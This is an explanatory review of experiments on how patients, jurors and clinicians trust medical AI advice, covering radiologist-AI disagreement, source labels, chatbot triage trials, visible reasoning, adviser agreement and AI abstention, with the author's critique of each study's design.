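The average of 4.01 is still on the agreement side of the 3.5 midpoint, but it is 0.56 points (roughly 0.4 standard deviations) lower than for the radiologist working alone. Participants were also less willing to recommend this radiologist to family and friends (6.47 out of 10, compared with 7.24 to 7.43 in the other groups).

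When the AI system agreed with the radiologist, participants were no more reassured than when there was no AI system. This may be because they did not know how accurate the system was, and the report did not state whether the radiologist had seen the AI reading first.

People gave the radiologist's advice more weight than the AI system's. When both advised waiting, 36.7% of people still wanted immediate imaging. That share rose by 15.4 percentage points when only the AI system advised against waiting, and by 27.8 points, nearly twice as much, when only the radiologist did. The 12.4-point difference between these two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, since its plausible range is about 6 to 19 points.

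Madanay and colleagues conclude that radiologists may face no penalty for recommending more testing than an AI system does. The design supports this only weakly, because the radiologist who worked without AI always advised waiting. People tend to see practitioners who recommend a procedure as more expert, so a radiologist who advised immediate imaging without AI might have scored, say, 5.0 for agreement. A score of 4.63 would then be a penalty too.

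People also lean towards action when deciding whether to have a biopsy. Detjen, Densky and colleagues (2025) gave people advice from a physician and an AI system after breast screening. When both advised a biopsy, 99% agreed to it, and when both advised against it, 25% still wanted one. When the two disagreed, 97% followed the physician, which must refer to cases where the physician recommended the biopsy, because 66% followed the AI system when it was the one recommending it.

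On that reading, a warning from the AI system alone raised the share choosing a biopsy by 41 percentage points, and a warning from the physician alone raised it by 72. In both studies, then, the AI system's warning had a little over half the effect of the physician's. But the physician's figure was close to the maximum possible, so the comparison may understate the physician's influence.

People may think an unnecessary test is a smaller mistake than a missed cancer. They may also trust a medical AI system more when it gives bad news. The American Marketing Association summarises experiments by Gaczek and colleagues that found this effect, particularly among people who were anxious about their health. Madanay and colleagues worry that doctors who expect such reactions will order tests and procedures that patients don't need.

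### People who want more treatment and people who want less

Madanay and colleagues also asked participants whether they generally preferred to wait or to act in medical situations, and whether they wanted only what was necessary or everything possible. They classed 650 as maximizers (who favour more treatment), 302 as minimizers (who favour less) and 654 as neutral.

When the radiologist advised more testing than the AI system, maximizers agreed with the radiologist 0.82 points more than neutral participants did, and minimizers 0.43 points less. The 1.25-point difference between maximizers and minimizers is more than twice the average penalty for advising less testing. The average of 4.63 in this group therefore combines people who strongly approved of the radiologist with people who had doubts.

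When the radiologist advised less testing than the AI system, maximizers' agreement with the radiologist was 0.47 points lower than that of neutral participants. Minimizers' agreement was only 0.14 points higher, which was not statistically significant. Madanay and colleagues suggest that minimizers may not have sided more with the radiologist because they thought the AI system more accurate and deferred to it, or because the mention of cancer made them more willing to have tests.

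Both explanations may be unnecessary, because there were few minimizers and the plausible range for their result is about −0.2 to 0.5 points. They may have favoured the radiologist who advised less testing about as much as they marked down the one who advised more. Participants also reported their preferences after reading the scan results, so a frightening result may have affected some answers.

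If Anna is a minimizer, she might welcome an AI system that advises waiting and question one that advises surgery, even if both systems are equally accurate. Her reaction would then be weak evidence of how much she trusts AI.

### A doctor who asks for a second opinion

In the lung study, participants read a report that already contained both opinions. In *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 people talked to a chatbot in the role of a doctor, called Dr. Alex, which then offered to consult an AI assistant. According to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, it would have been impractical to have human doctors give so many people a consistent consultation.

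Dr. Alex talked to each participant about everyday stress and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that aims to change habits of thought and behaviour. An assistant called CareBot then agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

Disagreement between the AI system and the doctor made participants see more medical uncertainty, which was associated with less trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier, possibly because a doctor who consults a machine and gets the same answer seems to have let it do the work. Penn State's press release links laziness to disagreement instead, but the paper's abstract is the better guide to its results.

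The experiment was small. If the researchers split participants into two equal groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. They also did not control how much uncertainty each person perceived, so people who already distrusted the doctor may have been quicker to see the matter as uncertain. According to Penn State, the effects appeared only when participants found Dr. Alex human-like. The other participants may have felt that one chatbot was contradicting another.

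When an AI system disagrees with the doctor, Chen suggests that the doctor tell the patient a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring. This might protect trust but could leave the patient unaware of the disagreement. Sundar suggests explaining why the AI system might be wrong, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients and this patient is not one. This seems better for a patient who has to decide whom to follow, because it gives her a reason to weigh.

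### Learning that the doctor used AI

Patients often learn that their doctor used AI but not what it recommended. Knowing that the doctor used AI can be enough to reduce trust. In a randomized survey, Chen and Cui (2025), *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found that AI assistance had a large negative effect. Average scores were similar whether the doctor used AI moderately (0.34) or extensively (0.30). EMARKETER's *Consumers who know a lot about AI are less trusting* reports that the 1,762 respondents trusted a doctor who used AI less, both as a professional and as a person.

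People do not necessarily reject advice they trust less. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, showed 1,185 US adults six medical scenarios. The doctor decided alone in two, used a risk calculator in two, and used AI in two.

Disclosing that a doctor used AI greatly reduced trust but had almost no effect on whether people said they would follow the recommendation. Relative to a doctor who used a calculator, the odds of trust were 1.35 times as high for a doctor alone and 0.59 times as high for a doctor with AI. The odds of trust were therefore less than half as high with AI as with the doctor alone (a ratio of 0.44). For intention to follow the recommendation, the corresponding figures were 0.88 and 0.84, a ratio of 0.95.

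The wording may have contributed to the loss of trust. Rossi and colleagues told participants that risk calculators use simple maths and can easily explain their predictions, whereas AI cannot always explain the rules it used. Each participant also saw all three kinds of decision, which made the contrast easy to notice.

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) avoided such comparisons by showing each person only one way of using AI. Participants in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. For some participants, the AI system only highlighted features in the eye images, and for others it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

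In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the decision was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when AI highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Some participants said they would prefer the doctor to reach a diagnosis before looking at the AI system's. The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 570 people.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision (1–7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–7) |
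|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, seen alongside the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen alongside the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

A diagnosis suggested by an AI system lowered trust only when the doctor saw it before forming an independent view. Participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor. This worry is sensible because a doctor who just repeats the AI system's diagnosis adds no second opinion.

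In the second experiment, highlighted features raised trust above the level without AI, so people don't object to every use of AI. But participants were about 25 years old on average, and the scenarios left out whether the AI system had agreed with the doctor. Every scenario ended with a worrying result that called for action, which may be why most participants were willing to follow the advice regardless of how the doctor had reached it.

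An AI system that monitors a professional can make that person seem more expert. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. Depending on the version, the technician checked the work in a reference book, asked an AI system to check it, or worked while an AI system monitored the scan automatically. In half the versions, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them, so every scan ended successfully.

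Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 with automatic monitoring, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI system for help, and 4.61 with the reference book. The technician had to stop and look for help only in the last two versions, so participants may have been reacting to this as much as to the AI system.

Kim and colleagues combined these results with those of an earlier study on academic advising and found that mistakes lowered ratings of the human expert but did not significantly lower ratings of the AI system. This is reasonable, since the AI system in these videos was always right. Participants never had to decide whom to believe, because the technician accepted every correction.

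### Jurors and a missed diagnosis

Unlike patients, who have to react to a disagreement before anyone knows who was right, jurors in a malpractice case usually know how things turned out. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two imaginary lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest.

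In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, and 50% did when an AI system had also missed the bleed. With five groups of roughly 260 people, that difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI system had found the bleed, nearly three quarters sided with the patient. As in the lung study, the AI system's disagreement hurt the radiologist, but its agreement did not clearly help.

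A juror can reasonably treat the AI system's finding as a sign that the bleed was visible on the scan. But the radiologist had to decide without knowing the outcome, and many of the system's warnings may have been false alarms. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI system flags 27 of those along with 78 healthy scans. About 74% of its flags would then be false alarms, but a malpractice jury sees only a case in which dismissing the flag was a mistake.

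Telling jurors about error rates helped the radiologists. When both the radiologist and the AI system had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once jurors learned how often the system's all-clear results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI is always right and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn otherwise. If the error rate was low, jurors may instead have concluded that a bleed missed by such an accurate system must have been hard to see.

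Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI system's warning also matters to jurors. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 people, again about a missed brain bleed. According to Penn State, nearly 75% found against a radiologist who read the scan once, after seeing the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after.

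This resembles the German finding that people prefer a doctor who forms an independent view first. But the radiologist who read the scan before the warning also read it twice, so jurors may have been rewarding extra care. Testing a radiologist who read the scan twice after the warning would separate the two explanations. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI system has missed the problem.

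Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation. According to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the US evidence shows that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice, but this may not apply in countries where court-appointed experts determine liability.

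### The missing comparison with a second doctor

The lung study, the experiment with Dr. Alex, and the 2025 juror study all lacked a second human doctor who disagreed. They can show that people react when an AI system disagrees with the doctor, but not whether people would react more or less strongly if another doctor disagreed.

In the lung study, the share choosing immediate imaging rose from 36.7% to 52.1% when the AI system disagreed with the radiologist's advice to wait. People give an AI system less weight than a second radiologist if the same warning from a second radiologist would have raised the share to, say, 65%, and more weight if it would have raised it only to 45%. If the share would have been about 52% in either case, people would be reacting to the disagreement regardless of who disagreed.

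In the same study, the radiologist influenced participants more than the AI system did. This may be because the radiologist was responsible for the patient's scan, while the AI system supplied an additional reading. Participants might have given a second radiologist no more weight than they gave the AI system, so this result doesn't show whether they would favor a radiologist over an AI system in the same role.

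Other research provides only indirect evidence. Madanay and colleagues cite an older study in which people thought less of doctors who consulted a computer program for a second opinion, but not of doctors who consulted a human expert. The study shows that the choice of adviser can affect a doctor's reputation, but not whether disagreement from a program or from a human expert would damage it more.

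Experiments outside medical settings have compared human and AI opinions more directly. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) gave people an AI recommendation and a second opinion from either a human peer or another AI system. Seeing both reduced overreliance on the first AI system but increased underreliance, and the stated source of the second opinion made no difference. However, a peer is not a medical expert, so patients might still treat a doctor's opinion differently from an AI system's.

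In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), laypeople doing a task about art used advice more when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than from a human. Dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion treated human and AI advice alike. But the human adviser was a stranger, and doctors usually get advice from colleagues they know and trust.

Researchers could easily add the missing test to the lung study by keeping the report unchanged and replacing the AI system's name with that of a second radiologist. With about 380 people per group, close to the group sizes Madanay and colleagues used, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in the share choosing immediate imaging. To have the same chance of detecting a five-point difference, they would need about 1,550 people per group.

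Researchers would also have to tell participants how accurate each adviser was, or at least ask what participants assumed. Someone who gives an AI system less weight than a second radiologist may be prejudiced against machines, or may just believe that the radiologist is more often right.

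## Experiments on whether people can tell good AI advice from bad

People can trust AI advice without trusting it more when it is right. Ben and Clara both trusted their adviser, but only Clara followed its advice more often when it was right.

To test whether people follow good AI advice and reject bad advice, researchers have to include advice they know is wrong, but many experiments on trust in AI include none. Companies have since replaced most of the systems tested, so the results may not hold for current ones.

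### Accurate and inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, preprint 2024, *NEJM AI* 2025) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 AI answers of each kind and 30 answers by HealthTap doctors.

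In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right 50–53% of the time, no better than chance. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they guessed right or wrong.

In the second, 96 people imagined being the patient and rated answers without knowing who wrote them.

| Hidden source | Called the answer valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–5) |
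|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Shekar and colleagues stress that people rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Comparing the low-accuracy AI answers with the accurate ones is more useful for judging whether people can tell good AI advice from bad. Participants trusted the accurate AI answers 0.20 points more (about 0.2 standard deviations) and were 0.15 points more willing to follow them (about 0.1 standard deviations). They may have had a slight sense of which answers were better, but willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers.

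The low-accuracy group could include answers that no physician had rejected, because the physicians could say yes, maybe or no, and an answer counted as low accuracy if most of them said "maybe" or worse. The physicians also knew that the answers came from AI. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower. Knowing the source may therefore have led physicians to place some acceptable answers in the low-accuracy group, which would make participants look worse at spotting errors than they were.

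### Why hidden and labelled sources can give opposite results

When researchers hide the source of advice, people can judge only the text. If researchers instead label the same text with different sources, any difference in ratings comes from what people believe about those sources. Someone can prefer the way a chatbot writes and still think less of advice because a chatbot wrote it.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports an experiment in which participants rated answers that ChatGPT and physicians gave to patients' questions in an online forum. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers higher for empathy, quality and trust. But they also found answers more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. ChatGPT's answers received the highest empathy ratings when they were attributed to a physician.

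When people have to guess who wrote medical advice, they seem to assume that AI's advice is worse. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, volunteers who didn't know the sources preferred chatbots' answers about enlarged prostates to urologists' answers, but then guessed that the answers they liked less came from a chatbot.

In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each of 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The label made little difference to most ratings. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the doctor label had no significant effect for inaccurate AI answers. Only about a third of the participants saw each label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on the inaccurate answers.

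People sometimes rate experts' arguments above AI's even when the source is hidden. SciComm Bites' *Does Information Source Matter in Health Communication?* describes two German studies by Beckmann, Link and Bachl (2025). In the first, 294 people rated unlabelled arguments for flu vaccination, and rated the experts' arguments as stronger than GPT-3's (3.59 against 3.35) and more correct (3.81 against 3.68). In the second, 1,029 people read a single expert argument under different labels. Ratings were highest when the label named Germany's vaccination committee and lowest when it named ChatGPT. When the label named both, ratings were about as low as for ChatGPT alone.

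Differences between the human texts probably explain part of the conflict between the hidden-source results. The German arguments came from public health institutions, which had time to edit them. The HealthTap doctors were writing quick replies to strangers, and some of their replies contain spelling mistakes and unfinished sentences. Whether people prefer AI answers to doctors' answers may depend on how carefully the doctors wrote.

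Patients' trust also depends on the type of question. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. They found the two about equally trustworthy for general patient education. For medical decisions, 49% of ratings of the chatbot's replies were "slightly trustworthy" or worse, compared with 7% for the physicians'.

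Anna usually knows when she is asking a chatbot, so experiments with labelled sources are closer to her situation. Experiments with hidden sources are more like her getting a message from her clinic without knowing that an AI system drafted it. Neither kind measures calibration unless some of the advice is wrong. A label that lowers trust in every AI answer equally will lead people to reject more advice, both good and bad.

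### Advice that fits what people expect

If people can't recognise accurate advice, they may judge it by something else, such as whether it agrees with common sense. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested this in July 2025 with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which a patient got advice from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The researchers varied only who supposedly gave the advice, so the results reflect people's views of nurses and AI rather than the accuracy of a real system.

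One patient wanted to lower her cholesterol and another had chest discomfort. Some participants read the intuitive advice that the first patient should cut down on saturated fat and the second should go to the emergency department. Others read the counterintuitive advice that full-fat dairy was fine if the first patient ate fewer carbohydrates, and that the second patient's discomfort was probably acid reflux. The researchers describe both kinds of advice as accurate.

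On a five-point credibility scale, advice from the human nurse scored 3.53, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12. The source and the intuitiveness of the advice each accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in ratings.

Intuitiveness mattered more than the source when participants rated whether the patient should follow the advice. On a four-point scale, intuitive advice scored 3.40 and counterintuitive advice 3.12. Advice from the human nurse scored 3.36, and advice from the two AI sources scored 3.20 and 3.22. Intuitiveness accounted for about 5% of the variation and the source for about 1%. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source, but their results support this only for following the advice, not for its credibility.

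People rated counterintuitive advice as less credible, and the drop was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20 points). Some of this caution is sensible, because an untreated heart attack can kill, while an unnecessary trip to hospital wastes time and money.

Judging advice by common sense leads people to reject correct advice that surprises them, as some of these participants did. It should also lead them to accept wrong advice that sounds natural, though the experiment included no such advice. Anna may think that widening a narrowed canal is the obvious remedy, so she might find a recommendation to operate more convincing than one to wait, whether it came from a surgeon or a chatbot.

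The AI nurse did no better than ChatGPT, so describing an AI system as a medical specialist did not help. People sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent, but the correlation was weak (.18). The differences between human and AI sources may be larger here than in ordinary life, because the researchers removed participants who couldn't correctly name the source.

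### Features that patients value but may not be able to see

People care about accuracy when they are told about it. Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes a December 2024 experiment in which Ana Bracic and colleagues showed 3,000 US adults pairs of imaginary medical visits involving AI and asked which they would choose. Each person assessed 12 visits, which differed in six features.

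An AI system that performed at least as well as specialists raised the chance of choosing a visit by up to 32.5%, and having a clinician present raised it by 18.4%. Participants also preferred systems with approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, certification from the Mayo Clinic or testing by a local hospital, and systems whose training data represented the population well.

Accuracy had the largest effect, but this depends partly on the levels the researchers compared. The AI's accuracy ranged from fairly ordinary to better than a specialist's, while a clinician was either present or absent. If patients were choosing between two systems of similar accuracy, the clinician's presence might matter more.

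Participants were told about these features, but a real patient would have to find them out. Even with a clinician in the room, she can't see whether the clinician has checked the AI system's output. Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warns that clinicians may lack the time or skill to oversee AI at each appointment. The patient can't inspect the training data either, and a published accuracy figure may not apply to someone with her condition.

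Certification is probably the easiest of the features for a patient to check, as long as she knows which system her hospital uses. But it is a useful guide to accuracy only if the certifier tested the system on patients like her. If she consults a general chatbot at home, there may be no clinician involved, and the chatbot may not be certified for medical use.

### People using chatbots to decide on care

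Asking people to rate a finished answer doesn't test how they describe their problem to a chatbot or decide what to do afterwards. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024.

Participants read one or two of ten invented scenarios about a person who falls ill at home. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use any other source, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers compared participants' answers with doctors' answers and gave each scenario directly to the models.

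| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of that group's responses included one.

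Much of the models' knowledge never came up in their conversations with participants. The models mentioned a relevant condition only 66–73% of the time, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

Participants left many correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of them correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of them correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have got about 34% right, so participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points. This is only a rough measure, because participants could also list conditions that the model hadn't mentioned.

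Some participants relied on poor cues. One explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have deliberately held back some information to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. This is a better check because the chatbot couldn't simply repeat what it had been told.

Some errors would have been hard for anyone to catch from a single conversation. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

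Participants were not really ill, and the scenarios covered mostly common conditions. Newer models may be more accurate or ask better questions. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether users would benefit from such improvements, and their other tests support this caution. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

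### Telling a chatbot less

People may describe their symptoms less well because they are writing to a machine. *Study Reveals Dangerous Flaw in AI Symptom Checkers* (Bartsch, 2026) reports an experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Some believed a doctor would read their report, and others believed an AI chatbot would.

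Reports written for the chatbot were less useful for judging how urgent the problem was than reports written for a doctor. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. The difference of about 27 characters is enough to say "started suddenly last night", a detail that could matter a great deal in someone with a headache. The pattern was the same among people who really had the symptoms.

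Wilfried Kunde, one of the researchers, thinks many people assume that AI only matches standard patterns and can't grasp what is particular about their case. If so, a patient who doubts a chatbot could tell it less, get worse advice and then have more reason to doubt it. However, no AI system gave advice in this experiment, so it shows that people gave poorer descriptions, not that they made worse decisions. A chatbot that asked good follow-up questions might recover the missing details.

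No group in the Oxford trial described symptoms to a doctor, so the trial can't show how much of the missing information was due to the chatbot. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, but doctors learn to ask for what they need.

### Fluency and a caring tone

Fluent writing could mislead people if it makes wrong answers as easy to follow as right ones. In the second experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people rated their understanding at 4.58 out of 5 for accurate AI answers, 4.48 for inaccurate ones and 3.97 for doctors' answers. The three sets of answers did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula, so the AI answers must have been clearer in some way that the formula doesn't measure.

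In research by Scharrer and colleagues, easy texts made people more willing to agree. If clear chatbot answers have the same effect, clarity would increase agreement with inaccurate answers about as much as with accurate ones.

A caring tone may have a similar effect. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* found that ChatGPT's answers seemed less hurried than physicians' answers and contained more praise for seeking help and more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings. These can be signs of benevolence in a human doctor, one of the three things people look for in an expert, but in a chatbot they show how the developers trained it to write.

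*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, reports that answers rated higher in empathy sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. This is a correlation between features of the answers. None of these studies gave people the same wrong advice in both plain and persuasive versions, so they can't show how much persuasive skill adds to overreliance.

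### Visible reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought. Some products show users these steps or a summary. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that seeing these steps can encourage people to defer to AI for bad reasons. Their paper reports no experiment.

Lack and colleagues observe that a model's intermediate steps look like human reasoning, which invites people to think the system has a mind. That isn't enough to make people defer, since nobody defers to every human being. But people may also believe that AI knows more than they do, and the two beliefs together make it seem worth obeying. The visible steps may not match how the model reached its answer, so a user who reads them has not necessarily checked anything. Lack and colleagues accept that the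 steps can make answers more accurate, but conclude that people should not ask models to give reasons for their outputs.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the closest experimental evidence, found that explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow an AI system but no better at catching its mistakes. Those explanations were not a chain of thought, so showing people the system's reasoning steps might work differently.

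The advice not to ask for reasons seems too strong for patients. Suppose a chatbot recommends surgery, and one step in its reasoning assumes that Anna has already tried physiotherapy. She knows she hasn't, so she can find the mistake without judging any medical claims. She can do this whether or not the steps describe how the model really works. She would go wrong only if she took the steps she couldn't check as proof that the answer was right.

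### Several AI advisers that agree

Anna might also ask several chatbots and see whether they agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how agreement among AI advisers affected 348 people answering non-medical questions in Japanese. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. The advisers were decision trees, which are simple statistical models, and each was right 70% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the advisers' predictions.

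Participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one when predicting income (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and dating (about 68% against 64%). Having three advisers did not significantly improve predictions of reoffending, and having five did not improve accuracy further on any task.

The table shows the share of people who switched to the panel's answer when they disagreed with most of its three members, depending on whether that answer was right. The figures for wrong advice are calculated from how often people kept their own correct answer.

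| Task | All three agreed: switched to right advice | All three agreed: switched to wrong advice | Two agreed: switched to right advice | Two agreed: switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People were much more likely to switch when advisers agreed, but they switched to wrong advice nearly as often as to right advice, and slightly more often on two tasks. They responded to the number of advisers on each side and showed little sign of telling good advice from bad. Only about 30 people did each task with three advisers, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

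Following a unanimous panel can still be sensible, because advisers that agree are usually right more often than advisers that don't. In the reoffending and dating tasks, people's accuracy rose after they saw unanimous advice, even though they also gave up many correct answers. But agreement is weaker evidence when advisers tend to make the same mistakes. For each task, the decision trees in this experiment all learned from the same 500 cases, and Tsuchiya and Baba did not compare them with more independent advisers, so the experiment can't show whether people would discount agreement among chatbots with similar training.

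A single dissenting adviser made people less likely to give up a correct answer. But when five advisers split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy, and some participants said that disagreement confused them. If Anna consults several chatbots, one that disagrees could give her a useful reason to look again, but an even split may leave her in the same position as when her two doctors disagreed.

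### Advisers that sometimes decline to answer

A chatbot could also protect people by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an adviser that does this. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The researchers told some participants that the AI system would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it gave them no advice on two of the decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

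The effect depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among the 115 who rated their own expertise highest, 53.3% accepted the advice if the system had sometimes declined to answer, compared with 38.2% if it had always answered. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with the system that sometimes declined and 73.4% with the one that always answered, a difference that could be due to chance.

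The self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. When their first answer was poor, those with the system that always gave advice accepted 56.7% of it at first and 41.4% later, while acceptance among those with the selective system rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort with the selective system. How expert people thought they were predicted their reactions, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

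The experiment doesn't show that declining to answer helps people tell good advice from bad. All the advice was correct, so accepting more of it could only help. The researchers also chose at random when the system would decline, so people couldn't learn which questions were hard from when it declined. If some of the advice had been wrong, the same increase in acceptance might have led the self-rated experts to make more mistakes.

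A real system would aim to decline when its answer was doubtful. Suppose a chatbot would answer 80 of 100 medical questions correctly, but it declines 20 questions, 15 of which it would have got wrong. Of the 80 answers it gives, 75 are right. A patient who follows every answer now follows 5 wrong answers instead of 20, although she is no better at judging advice. But she gets no advice on the 20 declined questions, including 5 that the chatbot would have answered correctly, and the 20 may be the questions on which she most needs a doctor.

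## How clinicians and other professionals respond to AI advice

If a chatbot declines to answer, Anna can ask a doctor, but the doctor may be using AI too. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) cites an American Medical Association figure that more than 80% of doctors use AI, with 17% using it for diagnosis. Anna would then be relying on AI indirectly, which matters less if medical training helps doctors catch its mistakes.

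### Patients who contradict the AI's labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians enough evidence to discover that an AI system was wrong. The participants, recruited online, said they were doctors and reported over ten years of experience on average. They imagined using an unproven drug to treat 60 patients with a made-up disease. They read that the AI system had classed 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

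The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

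| | Drug works (correct rating 50) | Drug does nothing (correct rating 0) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians thought the drug worked better for patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive (d of about 0.7). They also gave a useless drug nearly the same ratings as one that worked.

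Following the labels can produce results that seem to confirm them. In the first experiment, a physician who gave the drug at the average rates would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only 14 of the 30 others. The gap arose because the physician had treated fewer of the others. The physician could find the mistake only by comparing the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often. In the second experiment, the physician had to compare treated with untreated patients, but would have left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

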